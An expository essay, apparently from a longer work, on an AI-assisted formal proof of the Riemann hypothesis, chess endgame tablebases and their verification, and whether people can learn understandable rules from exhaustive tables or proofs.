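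Conrad's complaint would be decisive against a paper in ordinary prose, since an author who does not understand the argument has no good reason to believe it. Alpöge had a good reason, because the kernel had accepted the proof, and he said openly what he had not mastered. Waiting until he understood everything would have kept a known result from others who could help explain it. The stronger complaint is that he left the explaining to people who did not choose the argument, and that Anthropic, which went public the day before the announcement, benefits from it whether or not anyone does that work. Alpöge says the cynical reading of the timing is false.

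The association also warns that mathematicians are being asked to entrust their research to machines that companies control. This is true of how the proof was produced, since Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that outsiders could not use. It is much less true of the checking. Anyone can download the exported proof, 7.7 gigabytes when compressed, and run con-leche on it in under four minutes on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads. However, Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so a tool from the company that produced the proof also helped with the best-documented verification of it. Other people's runs would have exposed a false report from the assistant, but a skeptic would do better to rely on those runs, or on a new one, than on Sutherland's page alone.

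Checking the proof cannot settle the association's claim that it fails to advance understanding as a century of work on the hypothesis has done. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a fine achievement but not mountaineering. The comparison suits people who value the understanding gained along the way, but those who wanted to know whether the thousands of results that assume the hypothesis are true have their answer even if the association is right.

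### A proof that people can read

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another proof of the hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, is an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. His manuscript is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. In a statement that Off the Kuff quotes, Masullo said that the draft was not at all fit for submission, and he took its imperfections as a sign that a person had done the work.

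The two proofs are opposites in almost every way. Masullo can explain his argument, and a specialist can ask him about any page, but no one yet knows that every step is right. At a page a day, one reader would need more than three working years to check the proof, although several readers could divide the job. Conrad knows the work well, but he is also Masullo's former teacher, and experts have often missed gaps in arguments they found credible.

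Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but it does not help settle whether Masullo's proof is correct. Kempe's conclusion was also true, though his proof was wrong. Alpöge's proof might even make readers less careful, since a wrong proof of a true theorem produces no false consequences to alert them. The obvious remedy is to formalize Masullo's manuscript. An AI system formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, but that proof was complete and experts had read it for decades, while Masullo's draft still has gaps in its exposition for a person to fill. According to Conrad, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

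### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that on 22 November, the day after the Lean communities certified the proof, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. Under the institute's rules, a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication and then gain acceptance from mathematicians around the world over at least two years.

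In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but awarded nothing. It acknowledged that it had written the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided what to do.

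If acceptance must come from understanding, a kernel's check cannot provide it, however reliable the kernel is. The institute is entitled to require understanding for its prize, but that is different from requiring knowledge that the theorem is true. As of early December 2026, neither proof had appeared in a journal. Even if one were published immediately, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

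## How endgame tablebases give perfect play

The seven-piece chess tables hold about 424 trillion results, one for every position with seven pieces on the board. Nobody will ever read them all, but the method used to build them is simple enough to carry out by hand on a smaller game.

### Solving a game

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win, loss or draw for the player to move if neither side makes a mistake. Perfect play means never choosing a move that worsens this result. People often use the term more strictly to mean that the winner must also win as quickly as possible and the loser must hold out as long as possible.

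A strong solution of a game gives perfect play from every position, including those that only a blunder could produce. A weak solution guarantees the best possible result only from the starting position. It takes much less work because it must cover every move by the opponent but only one good move of its own in each position. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team weakly solved checkers and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their programs searched forward from the start until they reached positions with ten or fewer pieces, then looked up the results in tables. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of Othello, also a draw.

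We can even know something about a game's result without knowing a single good move. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered a version of chess in which a player may pass. Suppose Black, who moves second, could always force a win. White could then pass on the first move and become the second player in a mirror image of the starting position, so White could force a win too. The two players cannot both win, so White can at least draw. A tablebase, by contrast, gives the moves without a general reason for the result.

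### A game to solve by hand

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. We can solve the game by working backward from the end. If no stones are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. A player who faces one, two or three stones takes them all and wins. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, so the opponent takes the rest and wins.

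The labels follow two rules. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Applying them up to eight stones gives a complete tablebase for small piles:

| Stones left | Player to move | Winning move | Turns until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loses | none | 0 |
| 1 | wins | take 1 | 1 |
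| 2 | wins | take 2 | 1 |
| 3 | wins | take 3 | 1 |
| 4 | loses | none | 2 |
| 5 | wins | take 1 | 3 |
| 6 | wins | take 2 | 3 |
| 7 | wins | take 3 | 3 |
| 8 | loses | none | 4 |

The losing piles, 0, 4 and 8, are all multiples of four. If a player facing one of them takes t stones, the opponent can take 4 − t, which leaves another multiple of four. This continues until the same player faces an empty pile and loses. Any other pile leaves a remainder of one, two or three when divided by four, and the right move is to take that many stones.

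Anyone who knows this rule can play without the table. The table stops at eight stones, but the rule also covers a pile of 1,000,002, where the right move is to take two. The argument about t and 4 − t proves the rule for every pile, which a longer table would not do.

### The same steps on a chessboard

In 1965, the American mathematician Richard Bellman proposed solving chess endings backward, a method programmers call retrograde analysis. A program lists every position with a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks the checkmates. It then works back from the checkmates one half-move (one player's turn) at a time.

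Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White is to move. (The letter gives the column and the number the row.) The checkmates that the program marked at the start include two with White's king on c6, one with the queen on b7 and Black's king on b8, and the other with the queen on d7 and Black's king on d8. In the next round the program finds the positions from which White can give these mates, including those with the queen on h7. Then it looks for positions in which every Black move leads to one of those. One such position has White's king on c6, the queen on h7 and Black's king on c8. Black can move only to b8 or d8 and so loses in two half-moves. White can reach this position from the original one by moving the king from c5 to c6, so the original position is a win in three half-moves, or "mate in two" as chess players count.

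The programmer emarzion states the general rule in *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*. An unlabeled position with the winning side to move belongs to round n + 1 when at least one move leads to a position of round n. An unlabeled position with the losing side to move belongs to round n + 1 when every move leads to a position of round n or earlier. The program avoids going through all positions in every round by taking back moves from the positions it has just labeled and examining only the positions it reaches that way.

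A pile of stones shrinks with every move, but chess pieces can move back and forth forever, so some positions never receive a label. These positions are draws. No move from an unlabeled position can lead to a loss for the opponent, or the position would have been labeled a win. Unless the game has already ended in stalemate, at least one move must lead to another unlabeled position, or the position would have been labeled a loss. Each player can therefore keep the game among the unlabeled positions, so neither can force a win.

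A capture turns a four-piece position into a three-piece one, so a program needs the three-piece tables before it can build the four-piece ones. A pawn that reaches the last row becomes another piece, usually a queen, so the program also needs the tables for every piece the pawn might become.

A program that builds a tablebase can easily stop too soon. Joe Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) gives the example of king, queen and rook against a lone king, where White, if it is White's turn, wins in at most six moves. The program finds no new wins after move six. But Black might capture the queen, and White can need 16 moves to win with the rook alone, so wins that pass through such a capture could in principle turn up later. Hurd's program therefore has to continue to move 16 before it can prove that it had found every win by move six.

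### Why chess has no known rule of four

Some endings can be won with a short strategy. According to Hurd's figures, White wins all 175,168 legal positions with king and rook against king when White is to move. Beginners learn how to win this ending, and computer scientists have used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a written strategy for it always works. If Black also has a knight, White wins 48 percent of the positions with White to move. Nobody knows a short description that separates those 5,210,920 wins from the other 5,569,808 positions.

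The stone game has a rule because only the remainder when the number of stones is divided by four matters. The losing player has to change that remainder, and the winning player can always restore it. Nobody has found such a quantity for chess, where the result can depend on a single square. In one ending of rook and pawn against bishop and pawn, White can force mate in 72 moves by starting with a king move to h7, but every other first move only draws.

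Using rules in place of tables can introduce errors, as happened with that type of ending. In 1987 Jaap van den Herik and his colleagues computed a version of it with the two pawns facing each other. They lacked the tables for some of the positions that captures lead to, so they wrote chess rules to judge those positions. Hurd and Haworth recount in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that another researcher found faults in both the rules and the results, and that the team had to revise its statistics.

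Machines have not found a short rule either. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tried decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, as well as decision diagrams and a method that searches for short logical formulas. Syzygy, the format most chess programs now use, was still the most compact. Its seven-piece tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. Storing one of three equally likely results would take more than one and a half bits, so the tables contain a great deal of regularity, but even compressed they fill most of a large hard drive.

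In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to compute perfect play for chess on an n × n board grows exponentially with n. This rules out a quick general method for all board sizes, but it doesn't rule out a short, undiscovered rule for the ordinary board.

### From three pieces to eight

Thomas Ströhlein solved several endings with three and four pieces in his 1970 doctoral thesis. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had a table for queen against rook by the late 1970s, and he and others later covered all endings with up to five pieces. By 2005 tables existed for all six-piece endings. In 2012 two researchers at Moscow State University used its Lomonosov supercomputer to complete tables for nearly all seven-piece endings. Their tables filled 140 terabytes and went offline after a ransomware attack in 2021.

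By then a smaller set had replaced them for most purposes. Ronald de Man designed the Syzygy format, and Bojun Guo used it to compute a full seven-piece set in 2018. The chess site Lichess reported in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* that the computation took five months and that one of Guo's two machines had 384 processor threads.

| Pieces | Positions | Size in Syzygy format | Longest known win, in moves |
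|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte | 115 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | 243 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | 517 |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) | 584 so far |

The last column counts moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion that keeps the win. Another common count includes every move until checkmate, and by that count the longest wins take 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many of these endings, explains in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) that he prefers the first count because a few preliminary captures or promotions can inflate the second. In the 549-move win, a pawn becomes a knight after six moves, and the real difficulty lies in the ending that follows.

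The record for the longest win roughly doubled with each added piece up to seven, and people expected a win of more than 1,000 moves with eight. The longest win Bourzutschky found in eight-piece endings without pawns takes 584 moves. A longer one could still turn up, because most eight-piece endings with pawns remain unsolved.

The number of positions grows about a hundredfold with each added piece, which is now the main obstacle. In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Kirill Kryukov counts 87 trillion positions in the largest eight-piece ending, about a fifth as many as in all seven-piece endings together. There are 2,520 eight-piece endings.

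Lichess' *Op1* describes the part of the eight-piece tables that Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas released in 2025. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote until somebody captures something. Until then, every move leads to another position of the same kind, and after a capture the program can use the seven-piece tables, so it never needs the rest of the eight-piece set. Most other endings have no such shortcut. Computing rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, for example, requires the tables for 175 eight-piece endings that promotions could produce. The released tables contain only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and one of them often survives. They fill 63 tebibytes, which Bourzutschky sent across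 the Atlantic on three hard drives.

In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (May 2026), de Man, who posts as syzygy, announced a program that can compute eight-piece tables on an ordinary computer with a lot of disk space. It solved four knights against two rooks in under six hours, but that is one of the easier endings because its identical pieces make the table 48 times smaller. He does not expect a full set before the end of 2030 and sees storage as the main problem, because someone would have to host about two petabytes. Even a full set would be far from solving chess, which has around 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions.

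### The fifty-move rule

In tournament chess, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A forced win that takes 517 moves to reach the next capture is therefore a draw in practice. Chess players call this a cursed win for the winning side and a blessed loss for the losing side.

In 1988, after tables had revealed wins that needed more than fifty moves, the World Chess Federation extended the limit in the fifty-move rule to 75 moves for six types of ending, including two bishops against a knight. It dropped all the exceptions in 1992. The federation for correspondence chess, which people play by mail or online, has let players claim a win from the tables regardless of the fifty-move rule since 2014.

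What counts as perfect play depends on which rules the table follows. Under the fifty-move rule, the result depends on both the position and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. If 99 have passed, a player who needs three more to give mate is too late, although the same position would be a win with the count at zero. Syzygy tables partly deal with this by distinguishing ordinary wins and losses from cursed wins and blessed losses, which the rule turns into draws even when the count starts at zero.

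The tables also leave out castling, a joint move of king and rook that is legal only if neither has moved. This is harmless in practice because, according to Hurd and Haworth, the right to castle had never survived to move 49 of a game.

### How programmers check a table

A program usually checks a tablebase by working forward from each position. It generates the legal moves, looks up the entries for the resulting positions, and confirms that the original entry follows from them. For instance, a win in nine half-moves requires a move to a position that is lost in eight, and no move to one that is lost faster. If every entry passes, the table is correct, because wins in one depend only on checkmates, losses in two depend only on wins in one, and so on. A table that records distances is therefore in effect its own proof, though the proof is as long as the table.

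The check needs the distances to catch circular errors. A table that recorded only wins, losses and draws could wrongly mark as won a group of positions in which White just moves a rook back and forth. Each entry could follow from the next one in the cycle, and the check would find no error. If the table also recorded distances, they would have to get smaller at every step around the cycle, which is impossible.

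The check still relies on the program's own definition of a legal move. Eugene Nalimov's widely used tables came with a test that caught mistakes in several of them before release. But the test shared 80 percent of its code with the program that made the tables, so Hurd and Haworth call it separate but not independent. The test could miss a bug in the shared code.

Comparing independent computations is a better check. For every ending with up to five pieces, Nalimov's tables and Christoph Wirth's agreed on the number of positions in which having to move is a disadvantage for both sides. De Man's statistics for four knights against two rooks match Bourzutschky's exactly. When Schaeffer compared his checkers tables with somebody else's, he found errors in both.

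De Man left in some positions that no legal game can reach, to keep his statistics comparable. White's longest win starts from one of them, in which two knights check Black's king at once, although no single move could have produced both checks. The entry is correct for the position as set up on a board. Excluding it would have slightly changed the record, or at least its starting position.

Hurd and Haworth collected errors from throughout the history of the tables. One program overlooked checkmates in endings where the longest win takes a single move. Since larger tables build on smaller ones, the mistake spread from seven four-piece tables to 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece ones before Bourzutschky noticed it. Thompson warned users that his table for queen and pawn against queen ignored promotions to anything but a queen, and a later researcher still ran into an "error" caused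 by this omission. Schaeffer's team had to deal with faulty processors, memory and disks, as well as a compiler that shortened long numbers.

A program can also go wrong by misreading a correct table. If it mistakes the distance to the next capture for the distance to mate, it will refuse to capture an undefended piece, because the capture would start a new count and make the win look further away. In a world championship for checkers programs, KingsRow lost a drawn game because it misread an intact table file.

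Errors have continued to turn up in more recent work. In May 2018, according to *7-men Syzygy attempt* (2018), hosts of the new seven-piece tables withdrew some faulty files, and the builder replaced them. As far as the published record shows, the errors were few, and most did not last long. Even known errors in one table did little harm, and the grandmaster David Bronstein used it to win an adjourned game in 1975.

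### Tables with a proof

Hurd wanted a stronger guarantee than agreement between programs. In 2005 he wrote the laws of chess, without pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in the proof assistant HOL4. The definition of a rook's move requires the start and end squares to be different and to lie in the same row or column. He kept the definitions close to the official rulebook so that readers could compare them. He also had to state details that the rulebook takes for granted, such as the condition that every piece stands on the board, without which the definitions would have described chess on an infinite board.

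He worked with whole sets of positions, because writing out and checking a separate proof for each position would have been infeasible. He stored each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of many true/false patterns, and had HOL4 prove that each set followed correctly from the one before. The computation took just over five hours on a desktop computer and covered all four-piece endings without pawns, about 800 million legal positions. The results agreed with Nalimov's.

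These tables come with a proof that they follow from the laws of chess as Hurd wrote them down. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for the Kepler conjecture, because HOL4 relied on a separate program, BuDDy, to handle the diagrams, and a bug in BuDDy could have let a false result through. The method works only up to four pieces, because the diagrams do not compress larger sets well enough.

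Hurd and Haworth thought it more promising to prove that the program that generates a table is correct, as Gonthier did with his test for reducible configurations. In 2023 emarzion did this in Coq for any suitable two-player game and tried it on a Roman game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. One theorem is that every position missing from the finished table is a draw. emarzion thinks that even with improvements, the approach probably won't work for chess with more than four pieces. The six- and seven-piece tables that players use therefore have no formal proof, and people trust them because they passed checks and independent computations agreed.

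### What a table contains

For each position it covers, including which side is to move, a tablebase stores only the result under perfect play and the distance to the next milestone, such as mate or a capture. If the table is correct, a player can find the best move by looking up each position they could move to and choosing the one with the best entry for their side.

People can also establish a general fact by going through all the answers in a table. In Hurd's table for king and two knights against king, White is to move in 11,499,304 legal positions and wins in only 1,232, each time by giving mate on the next move. So two knights cannot force mate against a lone king unless White can mate immediately. The count establishes this but does not provide a reason that would have helped anyone predict it.

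Every entry has a reason. With the queen on h7, White wins because the king goes to c6, Black has two replies, and each allows a mate. The full reason for a win in 549 moves would have to cover every defense Black could try at every turn. Even if someone wrote it out, it would explain only that position, and a neighboring position might be a draw.

In the stone game, the same reason explains the results for 4, 8 and 12 stones, so one sentence can replace the table. Someone who had only the nine rows above and hadn't noticed the pattern could still win from nine, ten or eleven stones by leaving eight, but would have to guess with thirteen. Chess players who rely on the tables also have to guess when they reach an eight-piece ending that nobody has computed and that no capture settles.

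## What chess players could learn from the tables

Tournament players are not allowed to consult a tablebase during a game, so the tables can help them only if they learn something beforehand that is short enough to remember and applies to positions they have never seen. Since the 1970s several people have tried to extract such knowledge, and they could measure their success because a table gives the right answer for every position.

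### Browne against the queen and rook table

According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, Ken Thompson built his table for king and queen against king and rook to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy over whether such tables were feasible. Players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen wins, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book on the ending. Thompson's table showed that the win is harder than the books had made it look. The queen may need as many as 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate.

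In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won three US championships, played the queen against the rook of Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which defended by looking up its moves in the table. He started from a difficult position that he could have won in 31 moves, so the fifty-move rule left him 19 to spare. After 45 moves he saw that he would not capture the rook in time and conceded a draw. He studied the ending and later that month played a second game from a different position. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last one the rule allowed.

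In *Browne v Belle*, the chess.com user DavidMMIX recommends studying the last 16 moves of the second game, in which Browne repeatedly put the machine in zugzwang. A player is in zugzwang when every available move worsens their position. A rook beside its king is hard to attack directly, but the defender has to move something. In the right position, wherever the rook goes, the queen can reach a square from which it checks the king and attacks the rook at the same time.

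Two games aren't enough to show how much Browne learned, since the second position may have been easier. He won that game just within the move limit, but he took at least 19 moves more than necessary, because no position in this ending needs more than 31.

### Two bishops against a knight

Chess books had long judged the ending of two bishops against a knight to be a draw. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defense in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square with its king beside it, and players assumed it would hold. In 1983 Thompson computed the ending at the suggestion of John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*. He found that the bishops win from all but a few positions, although they may need as many as 66 moves, and that the Kling and Horwitz defense only delays the loss.

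Roycroft then tried to master the ending himself. He was a strong player, though not a master, and a lifelong student of endgames. He had earlier claimed to have mastered rook against knight, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him on winning positions in 1980, he played every move perfectly. In October 1984 he began to study the two bishops. He could use any aid except the database, though he had 12 lines of play that others had already taken from it. After a first test, he had unlimited access to the database, which showed him the best moves in any position and the number of moves remaining. He then took a second test.

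*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he was unable to master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, ran the project. In 1987, he and Ivan Bratko used the case to develop ideas about how programs might construct such knowledge.

Roycroft could explain only parts of one of the longest wins. In the first phase, White frees a trapped bishop or king, which may take a dozen moves. White then forces Black's king out of the center, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz defense, which takes about 14 moves. White needs about eight more moves to reach one of only four known positions that break up the defense for good. The fourth phase takes more than 20 moves, which Roycroft could not find in any textbook. He called parts of it excruciatingly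 slow and mysterious. In the last dozen moves, Black loses the knight.

In four of the five phases, White has a goal that a player can aim for and recognize when it is reached. The exception is the fourth phase, about a third of the win, where Roycroft could say only that Black keeps trying to restore the defense and ends up on the edge of the board. He could state the result of the ending in one sentence, but he had no complete method for achieving it.

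Roycroft could play the winning positions of rook against knight perfectly, although nobody has a short rule for identifying them. So a player can know how to win without being able to say in general which positions are won.

### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie's group next chose queen against two bishops, another ending that the books had wrongly called a draw. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts a line of best play in which the queen takes 71 moves to win, and asked them to describe its main features in their own words. As a model, he enclosed his own division of the ending of two bishops against a knight into five phases.

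Only three of the thirteen masters replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the other ten, but busy masters may also ignore unpaid work, so their silence is weak evidence of that.

The three replies are more informative because they disagree. One master found the play "very hard to understand" and saw no phases in it. Another saw a first phase end at move 5, a second at move 24 and a third at move 60. The third master divided the play into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen while the king looks on. If the phases belonged to the ending itself, we would expect good players to divide it at roughly the same points. But they had seen only one line of play, and might have agreed more after studying several.

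The master who saw the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60 wondered whether the phases were real or whether people invent them for teaching. The master recognized every maneuver in the 71 moves but saw no pattern that would help a player find them in the right order, and suspected there was none. Even so, players learned from the table that the queen wins unless Black reaches one particular defense, which Giambattista Lolli had published in the 1760s, so they would try to win positions they might previously have given up as drawn.

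One master also asked how White wins if Black's king goes to c2 on move 33. A table can give the winning move at once, but the player may then ask the same question about Black's next alternative. A single line of best play does not include the refutations of moves that nobody made, and knowing those refutations is much of what a player means by understanding a position.

### The human window

A program can play an ending by storing the answer to every position, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation, or by searching ahead to the end of the game, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People can do neither. The masters lacked a method between these extremes that needed little enough memory and calculation for a person to use. Michie called this middle region the human window.

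In the endgame of king and rook against king, for example, there are about 22,000 positions with White to move, counting rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Few people would memorize a table of that size, and calculating every line would be much harder. The longest win takes 16 moves, so if White has 16 choices each time and Black has four, there are 64¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, lines to examine. Beginners instead learn to confine the enemy king to a rectangle with the rook, bring up their own king, and shrink the rectangle whenever they safely can. The method fits into a few sentences and requires looking only two or three moves ahead. It always wins, though often more slowly than the table's best play.

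A method in the human window must meet a stricter condition than a surveyable proof, because a player has to remember it and use it while the clock is running.

Michie's interest went beyond chess, and the US Army paid for the work on bishops and queens. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought it dangerous to hand over tasks such as air traffic control or nuclear accident warnings to systems whose rules people cannot read. Van Emden and Vellino apply the idea to philosophy in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. They analyze how programs can trade memory against calculation in a chess endgame, and suggest that the window hints at what a machine's internal representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

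### Rules found by a program

Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, tried to get a program to find the rules. His program, ID3, builds a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a result. It starts with a set of positions whose results are known, splits them into groups using the question that best separates the results, and repeats this within each group until all the positions in a group have the same result.

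Quinlan tried ID3 on rook against knight, asking whether the side with the knight was bound to lose within a few half-moves. Michie (1982) remarks that chess masters recognize such patterns easily but that programming them by hand is effectively impossible. For one version of the task, 428 combinations of answers covered the positions. In a harder version, which Quinlan described in 1986, 49 yes-or-no questions sorted 1.4 million positions into 715 groups, and the correct tree had about 150 nodes. When Quinlan trained ID3 on only a fifth of the groups, its trees classified just over 84 percent of the rest correctly.

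A player may be unable to use a tree of 150 nodes, even though it is tiny compared with 1.4 million positions. The program orders its questions by how well they separate the examples, so a reader who follows one branch gets a correct verdict without learning what the positions on that branch have in common. The smaller trees were no better for players, since they gave a wrong verdict on one group in six, which would often make a player miss the win.

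The program also depended on the questions Quinlan gave it. In the stone-taking game, for instance, a program that could check only whether the number of stones is even and whether it is more than four could never distinguish a pile of two, which wins, from a pile of four, which loses.

In 1982, Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett at the University of Edinburgh addressed the problem of readability with structured induction. A person divides the problem into smaller questions that chess players would recognize, and the program then builds a small tree for each. They started with king and pawn against king, which textbooks already explain well. Shapiro went on to an ending in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook. His solution has nine trees on four levels, and the smaller ones determine, for example, whether the king is in check.

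Thirty-six features describe the positions in that ending, and they occur in 3,196 combinations. Positions with the same combination always have the same result, so rules that use these features can be exact. Later programs that learned from the same data without Shapiro's division into subproblems got more than 99 percent of the cases right. The division therefore added little accuracy, and its main benefit was that people could read the rules.

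Structured induction works only if somebody already has the right concepts, as Shapiro did for the pawn and rook. Nobody had them for the fourth phase of two bishops against a knight. Michie's group therefore wanted a program to invent the concepts as well, and Stephen Muggleton wrote one called CIGOL.

Michie and Hayes-Michie print part of a session in which CIGOL learned which positions with king and rook against king are illegal. The user entered two positions with the rook on h1 and the kings diagonally next to each other, on c4 and d5 in the first and on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first proposed the rule that every position with the kings on the c and d columns and the rook on h1 was illegal, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted.

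The program had found a useful concept from the locations of the pieces alone, which Michie and Hayes-Michie believed no laboratory had attempted before. But every beginner knows this concept, and a person had to recognize and name it. The 1988 report contains nothing close to a concept that would help with the fourth phase of Roycroft's win.

### Nunn's books

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, had the most success in extracting knowledge from the tables, and he did it by hand. He was one of the 13 people who had received Roycroft's letter. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books, on rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights, in which he analyzed more than twenty of Thompson's tables.

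Nunn judged each ending by examining positions himself, because he thought winning percentages could be very misleading. With a queen on each side, for example, the player to move wins about 42 percent of all positions, although the ending is usually a draw. Many of those wins come from positions where the pieces happen to be badly placed and the game is decided at once.

For queen against rook, Nunn describes a retreat in stages. The defender's rook first keeps the enemy king out along the fourth row from the edge, then along the third, then along the second. The defender then reaches a position that François-André Philidor published in 1777, and soon loses the rook. Each stage has a goal, as in Roycroft's four clear phases, and the goals are close enough together for a player to calculate from one to the next.

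The defense on the third row is the hardest to break. In the standard position, White can win by withdrawing the queen to f4 from the seventh row, where it seems perfectly placed. The rook then has no safe square on its row, so Black has to move the king. If the king goes to d7, the queen gives check on a4 and attacks from the other side of the board, which forces Black back to the second row. The withdrawal looks wrong until somebody points out its purpose, and then it is easy to remember.

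Nunn thinks that a strong player can probably work out how to break the defense on the second row during a game, but has to know the win against the third row in advance. Knowing two positions is enough for that. The method therefore needs a little memory and a moderate amount of calculation, which puts it inside Michie's window. Teachers sometimes recommend a slightly longer win than the table's if its steps are more regular.

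A player can know the plan and still fail to win. Boris Gelfand held a draw with the rook in this ending against Peter Svidler in 2001, and Dmitry Jakovenko did the same against Alexander Morozevich in 2006. Morozevich had reached the last stages of the win when he made a natural-looking king move that let Jakovenko force stalemate. Nunn's explanation had been in print for years, but one careless move can still give away the win.

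The books also gave players no general rule about which pieces beat which. In 1941 Reuben Fine wrote in *Basic Chess Endings* that without pawns a player must generally be at least a rook ahead to win. Thompson's tables showed that this was wrong, since two bishops beat a knight and a queen usually beats two bishops. Rook and bishop also beat two knights in most positions, though it can take more than 220 moves. The second edition of Fine's book repeated the rule in 2003, perhaps because nobody had an equally short one to replace it. Nunn ended his third book confident that people would keep finding friendlier explanations of endgames.

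### A limit of people or of effort

For some endings, people learned everything they needed from the tables. Roycroft learned rook against knight, Browne and Nunn found ways to win with queen against rook, and Shapiro had readable rules for the pawn against the rook. People learned only part of how to play two bishops against a knight, and little about queen against two bishops beyond the result and the one defense to avoid.

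Roycroft's failure is the best evidence that people have reached a limit in what they can learn from the tables, because he was an expert, had unlimited access to the answers and worked on the ending for a long time. But he was one person, and some players have succeeded in the ending without a full explanation. In a tournament game between Manotas and van Riemsdijk, the player with the bishops broke up the Kling and Horwitz defense and won the knight.

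The failure with queen against two bishops is much weaker evidence, because it rests on three letters about a single line of play. Chess players also have little reason to try harder, because the ending is rare and the fifty-move rule turns its longest wins into draws.

Some positions are hard to explain even when the pieces are familiar. *can we solve chess one day* (2010) discusses a position that could have followed from a world championship game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force mate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king from f2 to g2, which the post calls "a move neither of us understands". Anyone with the tables can confirm that no other move wins. To explain why, someone would have to find a shared flaw in the other moves that lets Black escape, and there may not be one.

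Gomboc and colleagues found no short formulas for whole tables, but players might still be able to learn a method. A player needs only one winning move in each won position, not a verdict on every position, and can take longer to win than the table's fastest line. So a rule can win from every won position even if it doesn't help compress the table.

The master who doubted that the phases were real estimated that the best players can see hardly more than a tenth of the way, or seven moves, into a win of about 70 moves. To win in 517 moves, such a player would need more than 70 intermediate goals, far more than Nunn's four stages. But a long win may need only a few ideas. The beginner's method with the rook shrinks the rectangle again and again, and Browne won the rook by repeating one kind of zugzwang. A person could learn the 517-move win if it also consists of a few maneuvers that White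 repeats, but no one could play it from memory if each stage needs a new idea.

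## Proving that a statement is true and explaining why

A tablebase gives a chess player the right move without a reason that would help in the next position. Similarly, some proofs show that a statement is true without showing why. Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it does both. In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), Mark Steiner tried to work out what such a proof must contain, and one of his examples was the sum of the first n whole numbers.

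### One formula, two proofs

The formula is 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction establishes it for n = 1 and then shows that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. For n = 1 both sides equal 1. If the formula holds for some n, adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. So it holds for 1, hence for 2, hence for 3, and so on without end.

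The other proof extends the pairing that gave 5,050 for the numbers up to 100. The numbers from 1 to n go in one row, and the same numbers go backward in a row underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that.

Anyone can survey the proof by induction or the proof by pairing that the first n positive whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. A person has to know the formula already to use induction, while pairing the numbers produces the formula and shows where the n + 1 and the half come from.

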